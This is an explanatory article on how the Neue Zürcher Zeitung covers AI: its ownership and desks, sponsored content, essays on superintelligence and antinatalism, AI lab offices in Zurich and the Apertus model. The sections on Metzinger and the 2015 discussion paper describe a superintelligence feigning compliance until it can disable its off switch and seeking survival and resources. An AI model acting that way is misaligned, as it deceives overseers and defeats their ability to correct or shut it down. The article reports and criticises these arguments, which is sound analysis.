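# The Neue Zürcher Zeitung on Artificial Intelligence: Labs, Risk and Regulation

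## The newspaper, its technology desk and the kinds of text it prints on AI

The Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) is a German-language daily newspaper from Zurich. First published on 12 January 1780, it is one of the oldest newspapers still in print and is regarded as a paper of record in German-speaking Switzerland. It is traditionally strong in foreign news, business and the Feuilleton, the culture and ideas section in which German-language papers run long essays, many by outside authors. Its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) has included company news from Silicon Valley, philosophical essays about machines that surpass their makers, reports on Swiss research and much argument about regulation.

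The NZZ's texts on AI come from its staff, from professors with no post at the paper, and from a commercial department. Readers looking for the paper's own position have to sort these texts by source, and it helps to know who owns the paper and what its politics are.

### Owners, politics and the editor's chair

The Aktiengesellschaft für die Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a company, has owned the paper since 1868. The purpose clause of its statutes requires the NZZ to be a high-quality publication, independent of special interests and *freisinnig-demokratisch* in outlook. *Freisinn*, literally "free-mindedness", is the old Swiss name for political liberalism, and its party today is FDP.Die Liberalen. In Swiss politics "liberal" means favoring free markets, limited government and personal responsibility, unlike in the United States, where the word is associated with the Democrats.

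The company is not listed on a stock exchange and can choose its shareholders. According to its annual report, the *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, it had 3,313 voting shareholders at the end of 2025. No buyer, or group of people acting together, may register more than 1% of the 40,000 shares. Under the *Statuten der Aktiengesellschaft für die Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, shares may pass only to natural persons, so a technology company could not buy them. The board may reject applicants who are not Swiss citizens. It may also reject anyone who is not in the FDP, unless that person professes the *freisinnig* outlook and belongs to no other party. These rules apply to shareholders, not to journalists.

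In its editorial guidelines of July 2022, the NZZ aligns itself with the spirit of classical liberalism and wants the state to act only where it is indispensable. It calls itself "liberal and not conservative", by which it means that it favours gradual improvements that can be revised later. It also says it is sceptical of ideologies and of trends whose advocates claim there is no alternative. One could guess at two conflicting attitudes to AI from this: wariness of new state rules and wariness of a technology that its sellers present as inevitable. The NZZ also promises a platform for a broad range of opinion, so an essay that contradicts its line does not breach the guidelines.

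The company had 208,800 subscribers in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. NZZ Pro, a premium digital subscription with analysis of geopolitics and the world economy, doubled its subscribers to more than 20,000, and digital revenue in Germany rose by 26%. The publisher has its own interests in AI. The board's chair, Isabelle Welton, and the chief executive, Felix Graf, told shareholders that AI's effect is comparable to that of the printing press. They complained that AI systems often use journalism without clear rules or payment, an issue that gives the company a stake in copyright law. The company also decided to raise its holding in the outdoor-advertising firm APG|SGA from 25% to 45% for 132 million francs, citing among its reasons that AI should do little harm to that business.

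The same annual report cites a yearbook from fög, a research centre at the University of Zurich, which ranked the NZZ first among Swiss media for overall quality in 2025. That score does not measure the newspaper's attitude to AI, which has to be judged from its articles.

Eric Gujer, who previously ran the foreign desk, has been editor-in-chief since 2015 and reports to the chair of the board on editorial matters. The paper grew strongly in Germany under him, according to La Télé's *Eric Gujer quittera la rédaction en chef de la NZZ en 2027* (2026). He will hand over to Mark Dittli, co-founder of the financial magazine The Market, on 1 February 2027 and take a new post as publisher for Germany, according to Swissinfo's *Mark Dittli wird neuer Chefredaktor der NZZ* (2026).

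The change set off an argument about the word "liberal". In WOZ's *Was heisst «liberal»?* (2026), Kaspar Surber called the Gujer years *deutschtümelnd*, a mocking word for overdone Germanness, and told the paper to think about itself. Two months later, in WOZ's *VR befreit Redaktion* (2026), he thought Dittli's appointment could widen the range of opinion. *Mark Dittli wird NZZ‑Chefredakteur* (Bueb, 2026), in the Berlin daily taz, called the choice surprising for the paper. WOZ and taz both stand well to the left of the NZZ, so their verdicts on its liberalism call for some caution. Every article the NZZ has printed on ChatGPT so far appeared under Gujer, and Dittli may want different coverage of AI.

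### Who writes about AI

The NZZ has no separate AI desk. Its technology editors work on a larger desk called "Wissenschaft, Technologie und Mobilität" (science, technology and mobility). In its masthead of 15 October 2025, the NZZ (2025) listed 21 people there, with Christiane Hanna Henkel at the top. In September 2024, the page with NZZ's *Die Müdigkeit wegtrinken* (2024), a column about caffeine, listed 17 people under the same desk name, so the desk had taken its present form by then.

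The clearest AI specialist among them is Ruth Fulterer. The HSLU, Lucerne's university of applied sciences, describes her as an editor for technology, science and mobility since January 2021 and highlights her articles on AI and ChatGPT. Gioia da Silva and Lukas Mäder work on the same desk, and Mäder also appears under NZZ Pro. Marie-Astrid Langer is the correspondent in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. They are two of the best-known AI labs, meaning companies or institutes that develop the most capable AI models. Because a masthead lists posts rather than subjects, the evidence that da Silva and Langer cover AI has to come from their bylines.

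The masthead lists an abbreviation for every journalist ("ful." for Fulterer, "gds." for da Silva, "lma." for Langer), and a small item in print may have only that abbreviation as its byline.

Writers from other desks also cover AI. Robin Schwarzenbach of the Zurich desk was in charge of a 2023 supplement on AI in education, and Reto U. Schneider of the magazine NZZ Folio wrote its report on universities. All editors now take a three-day AI course that the company set up with the journalism school MAZ.

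### Staff comment and staff report

That supplement, NZZ's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), came with the paper of 22 November 2023, eight days before the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. It has a comment and several reports within a few pages of each other, so readers can compare them directly.

Schwarzenbach's opening piece is a comment. It has an imperative headline, roughly "Fear not, try it out!", his name appears before the first sentence, and he writes as "I" and "we". He has no patience with teachers who ignore AI. He argues that they show they have no idea how their students work, and cites a survey at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences in which two thirds of students had used AI for their bachelor's theses. He grants that independent thinking is under threat and that universities must find a response, but he also sees an opportunity. Because ChatGPT is poor at being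 creative or critical, he argues, pupils can practise being better at both, provided they have read Goethe.

The label is plainer online, where the word "Kommentar" stood above Baumgartner's name on *Schrecklich schlechte IT-Projekte* (Baumgartner, 2024), which attacked the authorities' record on software projects. A staff comment is one journalist's judgement and does not by itself establish the newspaper's position, though in a paper with a declared editorial line it comes closer to the house view than anything a guest writes.

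Schneider's article is a staff report that starts in Nairobi, where ghostwriters made a living writing term papers for students in rich countries, at $13.40 a page on one website, until ChatGPT arrived and their market collapsed. Schneider then asked Swiss universities for their rules. None of those that replied banned AI, because nobody can prove that a machine wrote a given text. Detection software gives only a probability, and Schneider cites a study in which it flagged students more often when they were not writing in their first language. Universities therefore rely on signed declarations that they cannot check.

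His main expert is Mike Sharples of the Open University in Britain, who had recently given a talk to sixty lecturers and found that only three had ever used ChatGPT. Sharples estimated that 70 or 75 percent of students had. The best evidence comes from the students, all anonymous. One political science student, who had never been caught, had AI write whole paragraphs, stitched them together and used a second AI to translate the result into English and back into German to avoid detection.

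A reader can check most of this, because Schneider gives names, prices and institutions, but he also makes his opinion clear. He suggests that the student essay may have come to an unnatural end after 200 years, and that universities are bowing to the inevitable. Schwarzenbach goes further in his report for the supplement, on a German teacher who has ChatGPT play characters from literature. When the free version, as Gretchen from *Faust*, claims to be innocent of killing her child, Schwarzenbach calls the conversation nonsense and says the machine is bound to fail at such a task. A few paragraphs later the paid version, as Schiller's Fiesco, hits the right tone. Schwarzenbach was also judging the software of 2023. The NZZ does separate reports from comment, but opinion still gets into its reports, so a sweeping sentence in a report deserves the same caution as one in a comment.

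The supplement also carried ordinary advertising, labelled "Anzeige". On the page where Schwarzenbach urges schools to try AI, a training institute advertises courses in AI for working life. Nothing suggests that either influenced the other.

### Guest contributions

The NZZ labels articles by outside authors "Gastkommentar" or something similar, and gives the author's position in a line at the end. On 15 October 2025, for instance, Andreas Lienhard and Kurt Nuspliger, two public-law specialists from the University of Bern, argued against popular votes on planning decisions, using the purchase of fighter jets as their example. The label appeared directly above their names. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's essay on superintelligence is also a guest contribution.

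Sometimes a reader has to work out whether an article is by NZZ staff or a guest. On 1 December 2025 the University of Basel (2025) announced on its law faculty's site that Christian R. Ulbrich and Christian Rutzer had a full-page article on the impact of AI in that day's NZZ. Neither name is in the newspaper's October 2025 masthead, so the article was almost certainly a guest contribution. Its publication shows that the editors thought it worth their readers' time, but the argument is Ulbrich and Rutzer's.

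### Sponsored content: the Leonhard interview

The newsroom did not produce what may well be the strongest demand for AI regulation on the paper's website in late 2025. In *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät* (Müller, 2025), the futurist Gerd Leonhard argues that it is not too late to regulate superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Leonhard, who was born in Bonn in 1961 and lives in Zurich, gives keynote speeches and advises companies and governments.

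He would allow AI as a tool and put anything "godlike" under strict global rules. His model is gene therapy, where the law permits treatment and forbids breeding a "superbaby". For AI, he claims, such steering is missing completely. That is an overstatement, since the EU had passed its AI Act, a regulation whose duties grow with the risk of the use, in 2024. A superintelligence with an IQ of 50,000 is something people should not build, he says, because they could never undo it. (The number is only rhetoric. IQ scores rank people against other people, and 50,000 has no meaning on that scale.)

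His one concrete proposal is a legal ceiling on the performance of the chips that could make a superintelligence possible. He compares it to the ban on civilian use of reactors that yield a certain kind of plutonium. He does not say where the ceiling should lie or who would inspect the factories. A limit on each chip would make training large models slower and more expensive without stopping it, because developers use many thousands of chips at once. He gives the world until 2030, perhaps less, and expects people to change their minds only after a disaster, such as a financial system that is down for weeks or a long failure of air traffic control.

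Müller presses him on the weak point, which is enforcement. The great powers are rearming and have no interest in tight rules. Leonhard answers that he sees no institution for the job except the United Nations, which may first need rebuilding, and that nobody would survive an arms race for superintelligence. That last claim describes an existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. If true, it gives governments an excellent reason to agree, but it isn't evidence that they will. Leonhard wants Switzerland to play a more modest role as a showcase for the good use of AI, and he points to Denmark's plans to protect people's digital identity and support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

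According to a note under the photograph, the interview appeared in "Open-i", a *Verlagsbeilage* (publisher's supplement), of 22 November, and is a "Sponsored Topic" by NZZ Content Creation in cooperation with NZZ Connect. It otherwise looks like journalism, with a critical interviewer and an nzz.ch address. A link leads to the company's rules on native advertising, which is commercial text in the form of an article. The note names no outside sponsor. NZZ Connect is the company's conference business. The NZZ's *Organigramm Geschäftsleitung* (2025) lists it among the commercial units and shows the newsroom in its own column under Gujer.

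The supplement was published on 22 November 2025, since its online version is dated 26 November 2025. The year is easy to get wrong because the education supplement came out on the same date two years earlier. The education supplement was a *Sonderbeilage* (special supplement) produced by the newsroom, and its imprint names Gujer as editor-in-chief and Schwarzenbach as the editor responsible. The 2025 supplement came from the sales department, but the German terms for the two kinds of supplement look much alike on a front page.

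Leonhard's answers are his own, as they would be in a newsroom interview. The newsroom did not commission the questions either, and Müller is not listed in the previous month's masthead. Quoting the piece as the NZZ's opinion would wrongly attribute a call for global limits on computer chips under a rebuilt United Nations to a paper that favours limited government.

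## Essays on superintelligence, effective altruism and Silicon Valley

On 2 December 2017, eight years before the sponsored interview with Leonhard, the NZZ published a guest essay on superintelligence under "Literatur und Kunst" (literature and art). In *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* ("The compassionate superintelligence that does evil"), Metzinger (2017) imagines a machine that is wiser and kinder than any human and concludes, out of kindness, that there should be no more humans. Thomas Metzinger was then professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz. The essay is an edited version of his *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), which came out on 7 August that year on Edge, an English-language website where scientists and philosophers debate.

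### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence exists. It improves itself, draws on the whole internet and all of science, and has overtaken humanity for good.
2. It also surpasses us in moral reasoning. We, its makers, accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts.
3. It is benevolent. It fully respects our interests and the values we gave it, and it helps us with such things as policy advice.
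4. It finds that sentient beings suffer far more often than they can notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. Biological creatures almost never reach a positive, or even a neutral, balance over a life.
5. It finds that suffering is more than joy with the sign reversed. Suffering comes with an urgent need for change, a loss of control and a threat to the conscious self.
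6. It infers that people implicitly hold a value even higher than happiness, which is to minimise suffering.
7. It knows that no being can suffer from its own non-existence.
8. It concludes that non-existence is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. Humans cannot see this because they crave existence.

The story ends there, with the sentence "The superintelligence decides to act benevolently."

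Antinatalism is the view that it is better not to bring new beings into existence, because life contains too much suffering. Metzinger points out that antinatalists are generally not bad people and do not call for killing anyone. They argue against having children, and their position implies that humanity should peacefully end its own existence.

He never says what the machine does. Later in the essay it only talks, gently drawing our attention to its research and suggesting that it is high time to end the "ugly" biological phase on this planet. But he also predicts that humanity would immediately declare total war on it, and the NZZ version includes a sentence, missing on Edge, saying that the machine would of course know about this risk in advance. That sentence leaves readers to infer what a cleverer opponent might do with the knowledge. It does more than anything else in the essay to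 justify the word "evil" in the NZZ headline, where the Edge title has only "benevolent".

Metzinger calls the scenario a cognitive tool, intended to keep an important public debate from becoming ever shallower. He says explicitly that it is not a forecast, and he gives it no probability or date. He wants to show only that a purely ethical antinatalism could conceivably arise in a system superior to us. In the NZZ he also offers the scenario as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no trace of other civilisations if advanced ones are likely to be common. On this account, their machines presumably reached the same antinatalist conclusion.

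His real subject is the human mind. He calls the craving for existence our "existence bias" and wants to know how the brain produces it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that the brain keeps predicting its own future existence and then acts on the world to gather evidence for the prediction. Metzinger wonders whether the sense of being a self is a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind. (On Edge he remarks that Friston "has not yet fully grasped the problem of consciousness". The NZZ version drops the remark and calls Friston famous.)

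He considers a happier outcome, "Scenario 2", in which our lives might become truly worth living through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology, or because the machine rebuilds our brains. But even if all 7.3 billion people turned into "vegan Buddhas", he adds, wild animals would go on suffering. He also repeats his call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, because copies of a miserable digital mind could multiply suffering enormously.

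### Where a critic would stop the argument

The conclusion depends mostly on the premises that the balance of life is negative and that suffering takes priority over joy. The superintelligence adds surprisingly little to what is otherwise an ordinary argument for antinatalism. Within the story, nobody is in a position to dispute the premises, because they are discoveries by the best scientist and the best analytical philosopher who ever existed, but readers can still raise the ordinary objections.

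Metzinger shifts between the mild claim that living beings suffer more than they notice and the strong claim that their lives are bad overall. The first doesn't establish the second, because a person who overlooks half of their pain may still have far more joy than pain. When he concedes that his empirical premise might be false, he repeats only the mild claim. His argument needs the strong one, and he gives no data for it.

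Metzinger suggests that traditional surveys give suffering too little weight because the will to survive distorts what people perceive. This is his answer to the obvious objection that many people say they are glad to be alive. He may be right, but if every report of contentment is a symptom of bias, no report can count against the theory. Testing it would require a way to measure suffering that does not rely on what people say about their lives, and he leaves it to the machine to find one. In an article for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Metzinger (2021) extended the suspicion to researchers. He wrote that they too may find suffering an unattractive topic because of evolved self-deception, and may fear for their careers if they study it.

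The priority of suffering is easier to accept, since most people would help someone in agony before cheering up someone who is already content. But this rule about whom to help first does not imply that joy counts for nothing, or that one should prevent a life to prevent a toothache in it. Metzinger asks whether the machine would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority, and does not settle the question. If the priority is relative, enough joy can outweigh the suffering, and the conclusion again depends on the balance between them.

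The step about non-existence also has a gap. Nobody suffers from never having existed, but nobody benefits from it either, so it is odd to speak of the "interest" of beings who will never exist. David Benatar, a South African philosopher and probably the best-known living antinatalist, replies that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. If lives are bad on balance, Metzinger doesn't need this asymmetry, because non-existence, counted as zero, is better than a life with negative value. If lives are not bad on balance, he needs Benatar's asymmetry or something like it, which many critics of antinatalism would reject.

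Gloor (2017), in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, sees substantial merit in the idea of existence bias and many reasons for putting suffering first. He wrote the reply for the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers look for ways to reduce suffering. He objects, among other things, that Metzinger counts only how life feels and leaves out people's goals and where they find meaning. For example, a mountaineer who is cold and frightened for most of an expedition is not necessarily mistaken about her own interests.

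His main objection is that the set-up is underdetermined, and therefore begs the question. There is no single correct way to teach a machine "ethics", so its makers must first decide what the word means, and the machine's verdict depends heavily on their choices. If they train it on revealed preferences, meaning what people actually choose, it will learn that people choose to live, and the method will never allow it to conclude that they are biased. If it works from extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might become an antinatalist, but it might also adopt any number of other views, because there are many ways to reconcile a person's conflicting wishes.

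Metzinger does not believe in moral truth. He writes that normative sentences have no truth values and that the machine's task is only to work out what lies in our own enlightened interest. He therefore cannot defend its conclusion as a moral truth, which leaves open why its account of our interest should be the right one if humanity hears the whole case, understands it and still says no. He would attribute the refusal to existence bias. Gloor treats the question as a decision for the people who build such a machine. They could leave it free to reach a conclusion that nearly everyone hates, or they could rule that out beforehand and treat the wish to go on existing as an axiom. Gloor himself prefers a compromise between value systems that has the broadest possible support, which most probably excludes universal antinatalism and is compatible with Scenario 2.

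### The Swiss discussion paper and effective altruism

Lukas Gloor and Metzinger had already written about superintelligence together in a German-language discussion paper that the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation), an organisation with Swiss roots, published on 12 November 2015. Their four co-authors were Adriano Mannino, the foundation's co-president; David Althaus and Jonathan Erhardt, who also worked there; and Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel. The paper did not appear in the NZZ, but it is useful background to the NZZ essay.

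Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Julian Müller traces it to the early work of the philosopher Peter Singer in *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"). He writes that it took shape only when experimental economists began to measure what aid projects achieve. Effective altruists could then rank projects by how much good they do for the money and support only the best.

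Mannino, Althaus, Erhardt and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, apply the same calculation to AI. They argue that if enough is at stake, expensive precautions are worthwhile even when disaster is unlikely. They think that by the end of the century there will probably be AIs as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees. They see a possible existential risk because such a system could have any goal, and human, ethical goals are a tiny subset of the possible ones.

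The argument is standard in the field. Whatever an AI's ultimate goal, it will be better able to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires resources. If the goal gives no weight to sentient beings, the AI will cause death and suffering wherever that serves the goal. An off switch would not help, because a superintelligence would behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to stop them from using it. There may be no second chance to develop it safely. Mannino and colleagues consider it defensible to rate the long-term risks of AI research above those of global warming.

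Their demands are milder than one might expect from this. They reject a ban on all risky research as impracticable, since the work would move to countries with lower safety standards. They want more money for safety research and an international collaboration modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They would have ethics committees oversee some brain-like AI projects, as with animal experiments, if the systems were very likely to be able to suffer. The paper's four criteria for suffering are Metzinger's own and reappear in the NZZ essay. They recommend four organisations for further information, including their own publisher.

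Most people who fear superintelligence fear what this paper describes. The stock example is a machine that has the job of making paperclips and turns everything into paperclips, people included. *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (How could a super-AI wipe out humanity?), an article for the German broadcaster n-tv (Stoppel, 2026), still ran under the line "Schicksal als Büroklammer" (fate as a paperclip). Metzinger says explicitly that he means something else. He assumes that his machine has the right goals, and it does not cling to life, since a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence. (By the logic of the 2015 paper, it would still want to keep running until the job was done.) Unlike in the paperclip example, nothing has gone wrong in Metzinger's scenario, except perhaps our own judgement about our lives.

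It is doubtful that this is a separate danger. In 2015 Metzinger and five co-authors wrote that there is no "ghost in the machine", no true goal that an AI has before somebody builds it, and that the builders alone are responsible for its main goals. If they were right, a machine that turns antinatalist does so because of how its makers told it to weigh suffering, which is the familiar problem of specifying goals. They also warned against expecting every superintelligence to care about ethics as people do, yet two years later Metzinger assumed that the one in his scenario would.

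Longtermism, which developed within effective altruism, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill's version, in which today's 8 billion people matter far less than the hundreds of billions who could still live, provided we do not wipe ourselves out first. Antinatalism is almost the opposite view, and Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, a conversation with Benatar, contrasts the two. Both ask us to protect the interests of the unborn, but longtermists want to save humanity so that the unborn can live, while antinatalists want to spare them from living. Which view has the better case depends largely on whether an average life is worth having, which Metzinger's machine is supposed to have found out.

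Longtermism became a public controversy only after the NZZ had printed Metzinger's essay. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a polemic in the journal Radical Philosophy, dates the change of mood to November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, declared bankruptcy. MacAskill knew FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him. At least two of the directors involved had ties to effective altruism, according to Fortune (2024). The magazine concluded that a philosophy relying on individual contributions instead of market forces often loses out, even among its own adherents.

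The German organisation AlgorithmWatch, which also works in Switzerland, objects to longtermism for another reason. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions, whether of salvation or doom, weaken AI governance. An essay from 2017 is too early to show what the NZZ made of any of this.

### Gumbrecht's world spirit

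Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht sees the same danger and finds it thrilling. A literary scholar from Würzburg, he moved to Stanford University in 1989 and became an American citizen in 2000. Scheu (2018), then head of the NZZ's Feuilleton, edited *Weltgeist im Silicon Valley* ("The world spirit in Silicon Valley"), a collection of Gumbrecht's essays and conversations. The publisher, NZZ Libro, has the newspaper's name but was an imprint of another company, Schwabe AG, so a chapter counts as an NZZ text only if it first appeared in the paper. Readers can check this in the section of sources and thanks at the back of the book.

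The ties to the Feuilleton were close. In his preface, Scheu quotes the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who called Gumbrecht a "great rememberer", and cites an NZZ tribute to Gumbrecht as the source. The preface reads a little like fan mail, dwelling on Gumbrecht's black T-shirt, his deep voice and the energy of a man who gets carried away by his own talk.

Gumbrecht's opening essay starts in Jena in 1806, where the philosopher Hegel watched Napoleon ride through the town and wrote to a friend that he had seen the "world soul" on a horse. Hegel meant that history had concentrated at one point, in one person. Gumbrecht says Hegel would find the world soul today between San José and San Francisco, a small area that has changed the daily life of nearly everyone on earth through programming, much as Napoleon did through strategy. Gumbrecht calls Silicon Valley's talk of making a "better world"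 rather flat, but he is impressed by the best programmers' determination to build an intelligence superior to ours. He admits that one cannot think of such an intelligence without the nightmare that it might subjugate humanity, and he sees that threat as part of what gives Silicon Valley its rank in history.

He cannot find a convincing counterpart to Napoleon, who is central to the comparison. He rules out Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg on the grounds that they no longer develop AI and at best stage it, and he settles on Steve Jobs, with a "perhaps". His reason for excluding Musk is now out of date, because Musk founded the AI lab xAI in 2023.

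Gumbrecht explains the thinking behind the technology through Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher with a Nazi past whom he had not let himself read until near the end of his years in Germany. Heidegger distinguished between observing the world from outside and being at home in it through practical use, as a carpenter is with a hammer. Gumbrecht thinks engineers are like the carpenter because they want things that work and do not look for final truths. Heidegger also held that reality sometimes shows itself in ways that people can help along but cannot force. Gumbrecht thinks this happens in technology, among other places, and that the result may enrich life or destroy it, as at Hiroshima. He thinks the right attitude is *Gelassenheit*, a calm letting-be. This attitude does not imply any particular law, whereas Leonhard wants a legal ceiling on chips and Metzinger wants a moratorium on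 artificial consciousness.

Gumbrecht's tone is enthusiastic, personal and often self-mocking. He praises the Californian light, which he says warms the heart and still clears the mind. He knows that Europeans will hear provocation or "typically American" naivety, and replies that Hegel would have seen a chance to revive bold thinking in Europe. He says he has no stake in the matter because he has no iPhone, uses his laptop like his old electric typewriter, and owns no shares, owing to "flagrant" financial incompetence. He leaves out his employer, Stanford, where by his own account an engineering dean launched the start-up idea to help former students. He also calls his view a "philosophy or mythology" of the present, indicating that he is not offering a testable claim.

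In the book, Scheu also interviews Sam Ginn, one of the Valley's "young savages", under a headline in which Ginn announces that they are creating an artificial superintelligence that learns by itself. The next interview, with the Stanford Dante scholar Robert Harrison, is headlined with the put-down that this is how a child thinks, not a mature person. Ginn is more guarded in *To become truly intelligent, machines depend on human ingenuity*, an essay for the magazine Schweizer Monat. He writes there that machines could one day replace humanity as the dominant species, but that they would first have to develop consciousness. The 2015 discussion paper contradicts him, since its definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

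Gumbrecht mentioned the nightmare in only half a sentence. Eight years later, Löpfe (2026) reported in *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst*, on the Swiss news site watson, that the fear of extinction was growing and that several insiders were warning of it. In the sponsored NZZ interview, Leonhard compares AI to alcohol and cigarettes, saying that too much of a good thing is bad for you.

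## Reporting on AI labs and Swiss AI research

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it was opening an office in Zurich. Three leading AI researchers would work there, according to Bluewin's *Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024), a report by the news agency Keystone-SDA on the company's press release. The three, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, came from Google DeepMind's Zurich office. They specialize in computer vision, and OpenAI hired them to work on multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

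### OpenAI and Anthropic in Zurich

The NZZ covered the opening and quoted Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, who said he was delighted to come to "a leading European technology center". The quote appears in English in *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*, an article by Greater Zurich Area, the agency that helps foreign companies settle in the region. The press release described Zurich in almost the same terms, so Chen was probably giving a prepared statement rather than answering a reporter. The quote is OpenAI's praise for Zurich and doesn't show whether the NZZ regards the American labs as a gain for the city, as rivals to ETH Zurich for talent, or as both.

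Other outlets reported the news about the labs first. Greater Zurich Area credits the American magazine Wired with publishing the internal memo that named the three researchers. Anthropic gave its own announcement to Euronews as an exclusive. *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office* (Davies, 2025) reported on 13 February that Neil Houlsby, another Google DeepMind researcher, would run the Zurich office.

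The Tages-Anzeiger, the NZZ's big local competitor, broke the story of Anthropic's expansion in November 2026. It relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025), which the trade magazine updated on 25 November 2026, summarises what the Tages-Anzeiger found. Anthropic has rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former post office on the river Limmat, for an estimated two million francs a year, and can probably move in during the first half of 2027. Property experts think the space is enough for about 150 desks, but nobody outside the company knows how many people it intends to hire. On LinkedIn, only about 20 people say they work on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and half of them joined in the past six months.

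Whether this hurts ETH Zurich depends on where the new staff come from. The people OpenAI and Anthropic chose to start their offices came from Google, so another American company was the first to lose staff. Apple had also hired AI specialists from Google for a Zurich lab, according to the Financial Times. But the labs may not be able to keep hiring from Google indefinitely. Anthropic says in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, that its Zurich team works mainly on multimodal models, which OpenAI also hired its three researchers to work on. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data.) Two rich employers now want the same rare skills in a city of fewer than half a million people, and a university cannot match their salaries.

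Daniel Naeff of the ETH AI Center admits that competition for talent is growing and that not everyone benefits equally when foreign companies arrive, but he thinks turning them away would be far worse. His view carries some weight because he works for the institution with the most to lose. However, his job there is to promote innovation and start-ups, and he made the remark in *Greater Zurich's AI surge*, a promotional piece from Greater Zurich Area. Alexander Brunner, who like Naeff does not speak for the NZZ, worries more about customers than about talent. In a Substack post quoted by Swissinfo, he argues that good research and exciting start-ups are not enough if large Swiss companies buy their AI from American giants.

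### Fulterer's interview with the head of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, the founder of the lab that lost these researchers, gave the NZZ an interview. Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, introduces him as a polymath who had careers in neuroscience, computer games and chess before AI made him famous. At 12 he was the second-best chess player of his age in the world. She also calls him a candidate for the Nobel Prize in Chemistry because of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. He shared that prize in October 2024.

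The date on the English translation, 6 February 2023, is probably wrong by a year. Fulterer gives Hassabis's age as 47, but he did not turn 47 until July 2023. A machine made the translation, which explains the odd headline, in which Hassabis says the inelegant solution of "speech AI" disappointed his "research soul". "Speech AI" is almost certainly a mistranslation of *Sprach-KI*, meaning language AI, the technology behind ChatGPT.

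Hassabis's complaint is about scientific taste. Language models became good largely because companies trained them to predict the next word on ever more text with ever more chips, and a neuroscientist might well have hoped for a deeper idea. Still, the remark warrants some skepticism, because he was criticizing an inelegant method that his own company had decided to use. OpenAI had made the method world-famous, and according to the article's introduction, DeepMind was now working on a competitor to ChatGPT.

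Fulterer, an NZZ technology editor, opens the interview admiringly, as interviewers of famous scientists tend to do. Her introduction shows that she took Hassabis seriously as a scientist, but it is weak evidence of what she thinks of the power of his employer, Google.

### Apertus, a model with nothing hidden

ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model of their own, Apertus, on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open". The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone may download and use either size, even commercially.

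The developers call Apertus "fully open", which goes further than "open-weight". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models closed, so customers can use them but cannot download them. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. People can download the finished parameters, or weights, and adapt them on their own computers, but Meta and Alibaba do not have to reveal the full training code or the data. According to ETH Zürich's launch press release, *Apertus LLM veröffentlicht* (2025), the Apertus team also published its training code, its methods, the code for its datasets and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training. In principle, an outsider with enough computing power could repeat the whole process. Researchers can also look up what the model was trained on, which helps them trace the source of a mistake or a prejudice but does not prevent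 either.

The team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 40% of the data in languages other than English. It used only publicly accessible material and filtered out personal data. Many website owners use a small file to ask automated collectors to stay away, and the team applied these requests retroactively. If a newspaper added such a file in 2024, for example, the team would also discard a copy of its pages collected in 2015. That should interest the NZZ's publisher, given its complaint about how AI systems use journalism. Apertus at least has a clear rule, though it brings publishers no money.

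In *Apertus tested*, a review for the German technology site heise, Winkler describes another precaution, called Goldfish Loss. In normal training, a model guesses each token of a text, and every wrong guess leads to a small correction. Goldfish Loss leaves some tokens out of the corrections, so the model is never trained to predict the complete passage and is less likely to reproduce it word for word. The researchers also reported a failed attempt to train with less precise numbers, the kind of result commercial labs seldom make public.

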